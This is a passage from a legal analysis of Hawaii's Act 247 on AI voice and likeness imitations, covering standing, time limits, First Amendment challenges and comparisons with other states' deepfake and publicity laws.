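The act does not specify whether the estate can sue over an imitation published after the person's death, or only over one published during their lifetime. The better reading is that it can sue over both. The limitation period for a lifetime imitation would usually expire long before ten years had passed, so the ten-year rule would have little effect if it did not also cover later imitations.

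An estate will have trouble proving actual damages. A dead singer cannot feel distress or lose bookings, and the act does not clearly allow her family to recover for their own grief. The estate could claim the fee it would have charged for a license. Its best cases will involve advertisements, because it can claim up to $25,000 for each without proving harm.

The right to sue belongs to the estate, so being a relative is not enough. If the probate court has already closed the estate, someone would probably have to ask the court to reopen it before suing.

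A dispute from August 2026 shows how limited this protection is. A campaign ad used the likeness of the late Haunani-Kay Trask, a Hawaiian scholar and activist, and her family regards the ad as a deepfake. In *Trask family pushes back on possible AI use in campaign ad*, Cruz (2026) interviewed her sister, Mililani Trask, for Hawaii Public Radio. Haunani-Kay Trask died in July 2021, so her estate could sue until July 2031 if it had a claim.

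A claim over a political ad would probably fail. Even if the ad is a realistic digital imitation, it is likely to be exempt as political expression. It is probably not an "advertisement" under the statute either, because a candidate is not a product or service.

### Time limits

The Hawaii House of Representatives explained that the ten-year rule concerns standing, meaning who may bring a case. The rule does not give an estate ten years to sue over every fake. The Hawaii State Legislature's *HB2137 HD2* (2026) was the first version of the bill to make this clear, adding that the rule does not extend the limitation period under chapter 657 of the state code.

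An estate therefore has to meet both deadlines. If a man dies in June 2027 and a company publishes a fake endorsement by him in January 2037, the estate has five months to sue before its standing ends. If the company instead publishes it in January 2028, the limitation period expires first.

Act 247 does not specify which limitations period in chapter 657 applies. The chapter allows two years for libel and slander, two years for injury to people or property, and six years for personal actions that no other provision covers. A claim over a damaged reputation is much like libel, while a claim over an unauthorized commercial might fall into the six-year category. Until a court decides, a plaintiff can safely count on only two years.

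The time limit for suing may start later than the day of publication. In *Hoke v. Paul* (1982), the Hawaii Supreme Court held that the limit for a libel claim runs from when the plaintiff discovered, or should have discovered, the publication. Chapter 657 also allows up to six years from discovery if a defendant fraudulently conceals his identity. A victim could invoke that rule against someone who posted from an account in another person's name, though using an ordinary pseudonym may not count as fraud.

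Most American courts treat a web post as published once, on the day it goes up, so leaving a fake online does not restart the time limit for suing. But Act 247 defines "publish" to include "display", and a plaintiff could argue that a video on a public page is displayed every day.

That argument matters most for fakes posted before July 14, 2026. Hawaii laws do not apply to past events unless the legislature makes that clear, and Act 247 does not. A victim of a video posted in June 2026 would have to rely on its continued display after the act took effect. She would have a better case if the publisher reposted it after that date.

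### Suits by the attorney general

The attorney general can sue when distribution of imitations "involves broad public interest or widespread harm". Either condition is enough, and the act does not define either phrase. Thousands of automated calls in a mayor's cloned voice would probably qualify, and so would a series of investment scams that use a newscaster's face.

In these suits, the state can seek only "injunctive or other equitable relief", so it cannot collect damages or fines under the act. The Hawaii Legislature removed the bill's only fines, of $1,000 and $5,000, along with the duty to disclose synthetic performers.

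"Other equitable relief" could still involve money. Courts have long treated some orders to return wrongful gains as equitable, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) that a federal agency with similar authority could recover a wrongdoer's net profits for victims. Hawaii's attorney general could argue that Act 247 allows the same recovery from an investment scammer. This would help a retired couple who lost their savings, because they cannot sue under the act themselves.

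The state could also use its general consumer protection law, chapter 480, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for deceptive business practices. For a commercial scam, those penalties may be a more serious threat than an injunction under Act 247.

### Anonymous and out-of-state defendants

A remedy is of little use to a victim who cannot find the publisher. Hawaii's court rules allow her to sue an unidentified "Doe" defendant and then seek a subpoena for the account's email address, phone number and login records. It is best to ask the platform immediately to preserve those records, because companies delete some of them on a schedule.

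Many of the largest platforms are based in California, so a victim's lawyer would often also need a California subpoena, which the poster can oppose. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required a plaintiff to produce evidence supporting the basic elements of a libel claim before learning an anonymous critic's name. A victim with a convincing fake and evidence of harm should be able to meet a similar test. But the platform's records may lead only to a disposable email address and a service that hides the user's location.

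If the publisher lives in another state, a Hawaii court must also have jurisdiction over him. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let a California actress sue two Florida journalists in California because they had aimed their article at her life and career there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court added that a plaintiff's own ties to a state are not enough to give its courts jurisdiction over the defendant.

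A Texas supplement company that shows Hawaii viewers fake endorsements by a Honolulu newscaster should expect to have to defend a lawsuit in Hawaii. An Ohio student who makes a fake of the same newscaster for friends at school could object to being sued in Hawaii because he directed nothing at the state. The newscaster could sue him in Ohio, but the court there would have to decide whether Act 247 applied.

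Other states must generally enforce a Hawaii judgment for damages if the Hawaii court had jurisdiction. Courts in other countries do not have to, and a plaintiff may never collect from an overseas scam operation.

Collecting damages can be difficult even within Hawaii, because many people who make harmful fakes have little money. Victims have an advantage when the maker is an unmarried minor, since Hawaii law makes parents liable for that child's torts. A teacher imitated in a sixteen-year-old's fake video could probably seek damages from the teenager's parents too.

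## Whether the law can survive a First Amendment challenge

As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a court ruling on whether Act 247 violates the First Amendment. The legislature rewrote House Bill 2137 in light of a January 2026 ruling against Hawaii's law on election deepfakes. Most of Act 247 should survive a challenge, because it exempts political speech and lets only the person imitated, or that person's estate, claim damages. Its weakest part is the provision that covers any imitation that "causes harm", which can mean emotional distress alone.

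### Babylon Bee v. Lopez

The election law, Act 191 of 2024, applied from February of each even-numbered year until the general election. It banned distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. It covered convincing fakes made with AI or any other "digital technology". A first violation was a petty misdemeanor, but one intended to cause violence was a felony. The person shown could sue, and so could groups representing voters the fake was likely to deceive.

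A publisher could escape liability by adding a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, sued in June 2025. O'Brien wanted to post AI-made images of Governor Green, including one of him holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Neither plaintiff was willing to add a disclaimer. The state argued that Act 191 did not cover the Bee's satire because no reasonable person would believe it. Judge Shanlyn Park disagreed, noting that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news.

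Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), permanently barred the state from enforcing Act 191. She applied strict scrutiny, which requires a speech restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, because the law singled out speech about candidates and ballot questions. The law also treated broadcasters and online services differently from other speakers. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the state had not shown that fact-checking, public education or existing laws such as defamation would be inadequate.

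Judge Park also objected to punishing a "risk" of harm, since fraud and defamation typically require actual harm. Under Act 191, speakers had to guess whether a post might hurt a candidate. Officials would have had to guess too, which could lead them to enforce the law selectively. She therefore held that the law was also unconstitutionally vague. The disclaimer rule failed because it forced satirists to change their message. She wrote, quoting a California judge, that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

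Hawaii did not appeal, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, updated May 2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs. The state agreed to pay $118,237.47 in legal fees and costs, but the legislature must first appropriate the money in its 2027 session, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Joint Fourth Stipulation to Extend Time to File Bill of Costs* (2026). The ruling does not bind other judges, so a court considering Act 247 could disagree with it.

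### How the ruling changed House Bill 2137

The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General had just lost that case when it reviewed House Bill 2137 in February. The table compares the department's main advice on H.D. 1 with the enacted text.

| H.D. 1 | Department's advice | Act 247 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans creating an imitation | Delete, since a creator may never use it publicly | Deleted |
| Bans distributing an imitation "by any means" | Ban only publishing to the public | Bans only publishing to the public |
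| Covers an imitation "likely to cause harm" | Require actual harm or "legally cognizable harm" | "Causes harm" |
| Covers an imitation that "falsely implies endorsement or authorship" | Delete | Deleted |
| Exempts parody only with a disclosure | Delete the disclosure condition | No disclosure condition |
| Exempts parody only if deception is neither intended nor reasonably foreseeable | Keep only the condition about intent | No condition about deception |
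| Exempts labeled artistic or educational use | Delete, partly because "artistic" is ambiguous | Exempts educational expression, with no general exemption for art |
| Exempts newspapers, broadcasters and similar media | Delete | Exempts media that carry third-party content |
| Requires a label on publicly distributed imitations | Require it only where the person did not consent | No labeling duty |

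H.D. 2 followed nearly all of this advice, as the Hawaii House of Representatives reported. One recommended change, deleting the exemption for art, did not protect speech because it exposed more artists to lawsuits.

The Senate later undid two of the changes by restoring an exemption for carriers and shortening "legally cognizable harm" to "harm". The department had based the longer phrase on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court's main decision on laws against lying, so the shorter wording weakened the bill's connection to that precedent.

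### How a challenge would reach court

The First Amendment applies to Act 247 even though the act creates civil claims, not crimes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the amendment limits damages in a libel suit between private parties.

The Babylon Bee could challenge Act 191 before anyone enforced it, partly because the state's lawyers would not rule out enforcing it against the site. A similar lawsuit against Act 247 would be harder to bring because the act exempts satire and gives the attorney general only a limited power to sue. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected most of an advance challenge to a Texas abortion law that private citizens enforced through lawsuits.

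The question is therefore more likely to arise when someone sued under Act 247 raises the First Amendment as a defense. The judge could then rule only on whether the act can constitutionally apply to that publication. To have the whole chapter struck down, the defendant would have to show, under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That would be difficult, because the constitutional applications include fake product endorsements and investment scams.

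### Whether the act regulates speech by content

A challenger would first argue that Act 247 restricts speech because of its content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a town's rules that treated signs directing people to church services more strictly than political signs. It held that a law that regulates speech because of its topic or message must ordinarily pass strict scrutiny.

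The state would have a weak reply in the Ninth Circuit if it argued that the act covers imitations on any subject and from any viewpoint, and that it regulates the use of a person's identity without permission. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), an Army sergeant sued under California's right of publicity, claiming that the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on his life. The court held that the publicity law restricted speech based on its content and that applying it to the film failed strict scrutiny.

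Act 247's exemptions further weaken the state's reply, because a judge has to decide whether an imitation is satire, news or biography. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found a ban on automated calls content-based because it exempted calls about government debts. A court would therefore probably treat Act 247 as content-based too. But strict scrutiny would not apply to every claim, since courts have separate rules for advertising, fraud and defamation.

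Where strict scrutiny applies, the state would have to show a compelling interest. The legislature found one in preventing "fraud, identity theft, defamation, and emotional distress", but judges don't have to accept that finding. They are likely to accept it for fraud and defamation, but less likely to for every kind of emotional distress.

The state would also have to show that the act is narrowly tailored, and *Babylon Bee* helps it in one respect. The plaintiffs in that case suggested that Hawaii could have limited lawsuits to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. Act 247 is much closer to that suggestion than Act 191 was.

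The ruling hurts the state in another respect. Judge Park faulted the state for offering no evidence that existing laws were insufficient, and Act 247's findings discuss gaps only in federal law. The state's lawyers would have to supply examples of gaps in Hawaii law, such as defamation law's failure to help the widower in the fake video.

The law's defenders would have an easier time rebutting the argument that victims should answer a fake with the truth. A governor can deny a fake video on the evening news, but a bookkeeper falsely shown stealing has no such audience, and her denial may never reach the people who saw the video.

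A challenger might also argue that the act protects reputations inconsistently, since it exempts even a campaign video that its makers intend voters to believe. But in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed a state to address only part of a problem. Losing *Babylon Bee* also gave Hawaii a good reason to exempt political speech.

### False speech and recognized harm

The next argument is that the First Amendment also protects false speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to have won the Medal of Honor. Six Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the federal law that made this a crime. Four of them wrote that earlier decisions allowing punishment for falsehoods had involved defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm". The other two applied a more lenient test but still thought the law covered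 too many harmless lies.

Act 247 has a reasonable defense against a First Amendment challenge, because a fake breaks the law only if it is false and also meets one of the triggers. Whether that defense is good enough depends on which trigger the fake meets.

### The advertising trigger

The advertising trigger should survive a challenge when the imitation is part of an ordinary commercial. The First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection than other speech, and under *Central Hudson Gas v. Public Service Commission* (1980), it does not protect misleading advertising. If a gym runs a deepfake of a triathlete praising its equipment, the ad misleads viewers about whether she endorsed the gym. The act covers only imitations that a reasonable person would believe, so most fake endorsements it covers will mislead people in this way.

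Publicity law also supports this trigger. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency hired one of Bette Midler's former backup singers to imitate her in a car commercial. The Ninth Circuit allowed Midler to sue, even though the agency had permission to use the song. Using a voice clone in a commercial is closely similar to that imitation.

The words "in connection with" are harder to defend, because they could cover speech that does not itself sell anything. In *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), for example, Los Angeles Magazine had digitally altered a still from the film *Tootsie* so that Dustin Hoffman appeared to wear a designer's new gown and shoes. Although the shoe designer advertised in the magazine, the Ninth Circuit treated the fashion article as fully protected speech. Hoffman lost because he had not proved that the editors intended to deceive readers.

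A court might therefore protect a funny fake clip of a chef that a knife seller posts beside its advertisements, especially if the seller makes clear that the clip is fake. The chef would have a better case if the seller used the clip mainly to attract customers. Disputes like this affect only borderline cases under the trigger and should not put the rest of it at risk.

### The harm trigger

The harm trigger is harder to defend because it covers several kinds of harm with different levels of constitutional support.

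Liability for reputational injury is the easiest to justify, provided that the publisher was at fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that even a private person suing for defamation must prove some fault. The former student who made the fake recording of a school principal knew that it was false. A parent who reposted it, reasonably believing it was genuine, was not at fault, and making her pay damages would probably be unconstitutional. Courts prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional problems, so the parent has another reason to argue that "knowingly" means knowing that the recording is fake.

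Claims over misappropriating someone's identity for commercial gain also have good support. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire fifteen-second act. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing, because the broadcast threatened his ability to earn a living from the act. A voice actor whose cloned voice narrates an audiobook can make a similar argument, since the publisher no longer needs to hire her.

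Emotional distress has the weakest support. *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a magazine's parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother. A jury awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for the distress a publication causes them unless the publication contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

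*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) extended similar protection to speech that distressed a private person. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers." A jury awarded the Marine's father millions of dollars, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the signs concerned public issues and the picketers stood on public land.

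Neither decision rules out all claims for distress under Act 247. The jury in Falwell's case found that nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, whereas the act covers only imitations that a reasonable person would believe. The Court in *Snyder* also noted that speech on purely private matters often receives less protection. The widower's video presents an invented scene from a private man's grief as real, so he has a much better claim than Falwell or the Marine's father.

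But the act does not limit distress claims to cases like his. The First Amendment barred the verdict in *Snyder* even though the common law required outrageous conduct and severe distress, and Act 247 requires neither. Read literally, it covers even a cheerful birthday video that embarrasses the person imitated.

A fake can also be accurate in substance. Suppose someone uses a clone of a councilmember's voice to read an embarrassing letter that the councilmember really wrote. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a libel case, the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. Because the letter is real, the First Amendment might prevent the councilmember from recovering damages for his embarrassment even if none of the act's exemptions applied.

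The retired newscaster whose cloned voice reads love poems in a gallery would present a closer case. The artist could rely on *Sarver* and argue that the installation is expressive work. The newscaster could rely on the Ninth Circuit's 2013 decision in a lawsuit by college athletes against the video game maker Electronic Arts. The court rejected the company's First Amendment defense because its game realistically showed the players doing what had made them famous. The newscaster also became famous for what the installation has her voice do, reading aloud, but she read the news rather than poems.

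Vagueness is another problem. Requiring actual harm removes the speculation about risk that troubled Judge Park, but a publisher still has to guess whether a particular person will be upset. The open-ended definition of "harm" adds to the uncertainty. A Hawaii court could reduce these problems by requiring serious distress that a reasonable person would feel. Without such a limit, a court is likely to reject some distress claims on First Amendment grounds.

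### The fraud, defamation and crime trigger

The third trigger is easier to defend because courts already allow people to sue over fraud and defamation. A plaintiff who claims an imitation was "used to commit" defamation would have to prove defamation, including the publisher's fault, so the usual constitutional safeguards would apply.

The law's coverage of harassment is less secure, because the First Amendment has no general exception for harassment and Hawaii's harassment statute can apply to someone who intends only to annoy or alarm another person. A judge might hold that the First Amendment protects a post that was meant to annoy a public official but also concerned a public issue. The exemption for political expression would resolve most such cases before the judge reached the constitutional question.

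A challenger could also object that Hawaii gives victims of AI-made defamation an extra claim that victims of written defamation lack. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a city could not single out fighting words about certain topics, such as race and religion, for punishment, even though it could ban fighting words in general. Act 247 differs because it singles out a technique rather than a topic or viewpoint. Convincing recordings can also do more damage than written accusations, because people tend to believe what they see and hear.

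### The carrier exemption

The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General had advised deleting the exemption for media companies because a law that favors some speakers may have to pass strict scrutiny. It quoted *Reed*, which requires that scrutiny "when the legislature's speaker preference reflects a content preference". Judge Park had criticized a similar exemption in Act 191.

At the same hearing, the Chamber of Progress objected that H.D. 1 exempted the companies best able to challenge the bill in court and left small creators more likely to censor themselves.

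The enacted exemption is easier to defend than the one in H.D. 1 because it protects companies only when they pass on other people's content. The Supreme Court held in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) that a law need not face strict scrutiny if it treats media differently because of how they operate rather than what they say. Defamation law has also long treated a newsstand more leniently than the newspaper it sells.

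The comparison with newsstands is limited, though, because a newsstand can be liable if it knows that a paper contains a libel, while Act 247's exemption doesn't depend on knowledge. A station that knowingly airs a listener's fake recording of the principal could be exempt. A parent who knowingly shares it on her own page could be liable unless she too counts as a "medium" or Section 230 protects her. The state would have trouble explaining that difference as a way to protect victims.

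Even so, the exemption covers carriers regardless of what the fake shows or what view it expresses, so a court would probably not treat it as a disguised preference for certain content. It would be more useful to a challenger as evidence that the act is poorly tailored to its purpose.

### What severability would save

If a court finds part of Act 247 unconstitutional, the rest can remain in force. Section 3 of the enacted bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preserves every provision and application that can work without the invalid part.

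The triggers are separate paragraphs joined by "or", so a court could remove one without rewriting the others. If it struck down the harm trigger, the triathlete could still sue over the gym's commercial. The principal could sue under the third trigger by proving defamation. The widower would lose his claim under the act. The voice actor would also lose hers, unless the publisher had also used her clone to promote the audiobook.

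Deleting only the words "emotional distress" from the definition of harm might achieve little, because the word "includes" leaves the definition open to other kinds of harm. A judge who wanted a narrower solution could keep the whole trigger but refuse to apply it to certain cases, such as a public figure's distress over a harmless fake. This outcome is more likely because the severability clause covers applications as well as provisions, and it would protect the widower's claim.

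If the carrier exemption made the law unconstitutional, a court would probably remove the exemption and keep the ban. The Supreme Court did this in *Barr*, where it struck down the exception for calls about government debts but left the ban on automated calls in place, so the political consultants who had brought the case still could not make their calls. A person sued under Act 247 might likewise win the argument about carriers but remain liable, while newspapers and stations lost their protection.

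### Election deepfake laws in other states

Courts have treated state laws on election deepfakes differently. In California, Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election content, on August 29, 2025. The case began with a video that political commentator Christopher Kohls had made and labeled as parody. It used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her seem to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire".

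Judge Mendez held that California's law discriminated by viewpoint and banned speech that fact-checking could have countered, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the law firm that represented Kohls. He also objected that the law let people sue over videos that had not injured them, and he found no part of it that could be saved. Act 247 avoids the problem with uninvolved plaintiffs, and its separate triggers make it easier for a court to strike down one part and keep the rest.

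Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, California's removal law for platforms, but under Section 230. California asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. No public report of a decision had appeared by early December.

Minnesota's law remains in force, though no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A politician convicted under it can lose office. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label, challenged the law.

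The Eighth Circuit ruled against both Franson and Kohls on procedural grounds in February 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Franson had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. Kohls lacked standing because the law covers only a fake "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, and his parody label meant his videos did not qualify.

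That second point matters in Hawaii because Act 247 defines "realistic" in almost the same way. A defendant who labeled a fake could cite the decision to argue that the act does not cover labeled fakes. Judge Park read similar words in Act 191 more broadly, but that case involved satire that its makers refused to label, and she had to decide only whether the law arguably covered it.

In the Minnesota case, the state submitted a declaration by Professor Jeff Hancock as evidence that other remedies, such as more speech, could not counteract deepfakes. The trial judge excluded the declaration, which cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The same page, updated in 2026, describes the case as on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit by X Corp. In that lawsuit, a judge rejected X's Section 230 claim in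 December 2025 but did not decide its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

A newer ruling comes from Montana, which, like Hawaii, is in the Ninth Circuit. Montana's law requires disclosures on deepfake campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. On September 16, 2026, a federal judge held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it was not narrowly tailored (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

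All of these laws target election speech, most of which Act 247 exempts. The rulings are therefore a better guide to how judges treat vague wording and weak evidence than to whether a triathlete or a widower can sue. The California appeal could matter more because opponents of AB 2655 have also raised the First Amendment, and a Ninth Circuit decision on that argument would bind the federal court in Hawaii, though not the state's own courts.

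## How other states protect voice and likeness

Most states allow some lawsuits over the commercial use of a person's name or likeness, and since 2024 several have extended their laws to cover AI imitations. Act 247 covers more kinds of harm than the New York and California laws that protect living people. It is weaker against companies that make or spread fakes than the laws in Tennessee and Illinois, and it guarantees no minimum award to plaintiffs who win.

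Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act (Tennessee General Assembly, *Public Chapter No. 588*) took effect in July 2024. It added a person's voice, "actual or simulated", to the state's publicity law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Illinois's amended Right of Publicity Act has covered digital replicas since January 2025. California protects living and dead people under separate sections of its Civil Code, and in January 2025 it extended the section on dead people to digital replicas in films and recordings.

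New York protects living people under a privacy statute from 1903. A newer section, revised in December 2025, covers dead performers and personalities. New Jersey's April 2025 law is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue.

| | Hawaii (Act 247) | Tennessee | New York | Illinois | California | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone living; dead performers and personalities | Anyone | Anyone living; dead personalities | Anyone |
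| Still images | Unclear, probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes in commercial uses, but not under the digital replica rule | Yes in advertising and on goods | Yes |
| What makes a use unlawful | Advertising, harm, or a wrong such as fraud | Advertising or fund-raising; releasing a voice or likeness without permission | Advertising or trade | Commercial use; releasing a digital replica without permission | Advertising or goods; for the dead, also replicas in films and recordings | Making or sharing a fake as part of a plan to commit an offense |
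| What the defendant must know | That they are publishing the imitation, and probably that it is fake | That they are using the identity or, for other releases, that they lack permission | Nothing, except for punitive damages | Nothing for commercial use; for other releases, that the replica is unauthorized | That they are using the identity, if the person is alive | The unlawful purpose |
| Main exemptions | Satire, commentary, politics, education, news, biography | News, commentary, satire, biography, fleeting use | News and much artistic work, mostly through court decisions | News, politics, commentary, satire, biography | News, sports and politics; for the dead, also satire and biography | None needed without an unlawful purpose |
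| Toolmakers and carriers | No toolmaker rule; carriers exempt | Makers of tools for imitating a particular person; media that knowingly carry an unlawful ad | No special toolmaker rule | Anyone who helps a violator after learning of the violation | No special toolmaker rule; media that knowingly carry an unlawful ad | No special toolmaker rule |
| Money | Up to $25,000 per advertisement, or actual damages | Actual damages and profits | Actual damages; for the dead, at least $2,000 | Actual damages and profits, or $1,000 if greater | Actual damages (at least $750) and profits; at least $10,000 for a replica of a dead person in a film or recording | Damages in a civil suit |
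| After death | 10 years | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | 40 years | 50 years | 70 years | No period set |

Section 230 may still protect an online platform in any of these states.

### Fakes that sell nothing

The widower could sue in Hawaii because the stranger's fake video distressed him, even though it advertised nothing. In New York or California, he would probably have no claim under the publicity laws, which protect living people only against commercial uses. New Jersey's law would help him only if the stranger had meant to commit an offense such as harassment.

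Tennessee's law is broader than Hawaii's in one way. According to Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*, anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the use is unauthorized, is liable. A widower suing under the law would not have to prove harm.

This rule may not cover every non-commercial fake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, said the act lets recording artists sue over "commercial use" of their voices. The rule does not mention commerce, but Tennessee's older definition of "likeness" does. The law might therefore not cover a silent video of the widower's face, though it would cover one with his cloned voice.

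Illinois has a similar rule for digital replicas. Both states' definitions require a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person did not perform, and both depend on what a reasonable person would believe. A bookkeeper shown stealing in a fake photograph would therefore have the same difficulty suing in either state, unless someone had used the picture commercially. But Illinois covers replicas made with any technology, so a face swap done by hand would count.

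Illinois law also specifies what a person must know to be liable, which Act 247 leaves unclear. A parent who reposts a fake recording of a school principal is liable in Illinois only if she actually knows that it contains an unauthorized replica. To get the same protection in Hawaii, she would have to persuade a court that "knowingly" in Act 247 requires the same knowledge.

The broader laws could also cover harmless uses. Someone who posts a cheerful birthday video with a friend's cloned voice could be liable in Tennessee even if the friend isn't embarrassed, whereas Hawaii requires some harm. Hawaii's harm trigger already raises a First Amendment problem, so a rule that requires no harm could be even harder to defend.

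### Toolmakers and carriers

Tennessee is the only one of these states that directly targets companies whose tools make the fakes. Right of Publicity Roadmap quotes the condition that the tool's "primary purpose or function" must be to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The distributor must also know that the person has not authorized it.

A website that sells a voice model trained on one Honolulu singer's albums probably meets that condition, but a general video generator does not, even if thousands of customers use it to imitate celebrities. In Hawaii, the singer could sue the people who publish songs made with the model, but she would have difficulty suing the website unless it had published an imitation of her itself, perhaps as a demonstration.

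An older law can sometimes apply to toolmakers even if it doesn't mention them. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors accused an AI company of selling clones of their voices under invented names. A federal judge in New York let them proceed under the state's 1903 privacy statute. The judge did not need a special rule about tools because the company was selling the voices themselves.

In Illinois, a business of any kind can be liable if it helps someone violate the law after learning of the violation. Tennessee and California hold a newspaper or television station responsible for an unlawful advertisement if it knew that the person imitated had not agreed. Hawaii exempts the station even if it knew. The other states' approach is better because it protects a station that was deceived and still gives the person imitated a way to stop the broadcasts.

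### Minimum awards, profits and contracts

Illinois guarantees a successful plaintiff at least $1,000, and California at least $750. Those amounts alone are too small to attract a lawyer, but courts in both states can also order the losing side to pay legal fees.

Tennessee and Illinois would let the voice actor ask for the publisher's profits from the audiobook as well as her lost fee. A share of those profits can be worth much more than the fee.

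Since January 2026, a defendant in California whom a court orders to stop using someone's likeness must ordinarily comply within two business days of receiving the order. Hawaii's Act 247 allows removal orders but sets no deadline.

California, New York and Illinois also protect performers who sign vague contracts. They do not enforce a term that lets a digital replica replace work the performer would have done in person, if the contract does not reasonably describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A model who signed away her "image and likeness in any media" might avoid that term in those states, but in Hawaii she would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

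### After death

Act 247's protection lasts ten years after death, the shortest fixed period among the states that set one. The singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole died in 1997, so his estate could not use the act against a car dealer who cloned his voice today. It would have to sue under chapter 482P, Hawaii's older publicity statute, which protects him until 2067.

Tennessee also protects a person's voice and likeness for ten years after death, but the right continues for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially. The heirs of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, can therefore still have a claim. A family that never uses the right commercially would normally lose it twelve years after the death.

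New York protects voice and likeness for 40 years after death and California for 70, but only for performers and people whose identities had commercial value. A schoolteacher's family might have no claim in either state after her death, while Act 247 would give her estate one for ten years.

### A cloned musician in a car advertisement

A local musician finds an online video in which an AI clone with his face and voice recommends a dealer's trucks. Nobody asked his permission. He would have charged $6,000 for a real endorsement, and the dealership made $20,000 in profit from the video.

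The table assumes that he lives in the state concerned. It leaves out emotional distress, punitive damages and legal fees, and treats the dealer's profit as separate from the lost fee. It also includes the federal NO FAKES bill, which is not law.

| Law | Does it cover the video? | If he can prove the profit | If he cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii (Act 247) | Yes | $6,000, or up to $25,000 | Same |
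| Tennessee | Yes | $26,000 | $6,000 |
| New York | Yes | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Illinois | Yes | $26,000 | $6,000 |
| California | Yes | $26,000 | $6,000 |
| New Jersey | Only if it was part of an offense | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| NO FAKES bill | Yes | $26,000 | $25,000 |

Hawaii's deepfake law compares well with other states' laws when profits are hard to prove, as they often will be. A dealer's customers buy trucks for many reasons, and few will testify that a video persuaded them. But the law's $25,000 is a maximum, so the plaintiff should add a claim under chapter 482P, which would bring him at least $10,000, or $30,000 if he could prove the profit.

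In New Jersey, the musician would do better to sue under the right of publicity, which the state's courts recognize, than under the state's deepfake law. The deepfake law would matter more if the dealership did not exist and the video was part of a scam to collect deposits.

If the dealer had used only the musician's voice, in a radio commercial, the musician's claim under California law would be less straightforward. In *Midler*, the Ninth Circuit held that the state's publicity statute did not cover an imitator because the voice in the commercial was not Bette Midler's, but it allowed her claim under common law. The dealer could similarly argue that an AI clone is not the musician's voice, and the musician would probably rely on common law, as Midler did. Tennessee's definition of "voice" includes a simulation, so this problem would not arise there.

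The dealer might also face prosecution in Tennessee, where knowingly releasing an unauthorized imitation is a Class A misdemeanor, according to Holland & Knight. Act 247 creates no equivalent crime.

### Labels on synthetic performers

No one could bring any of these claims if the dealer had invented the musician. Part II of House Bill 2137 would have covered that case by requiring advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer".

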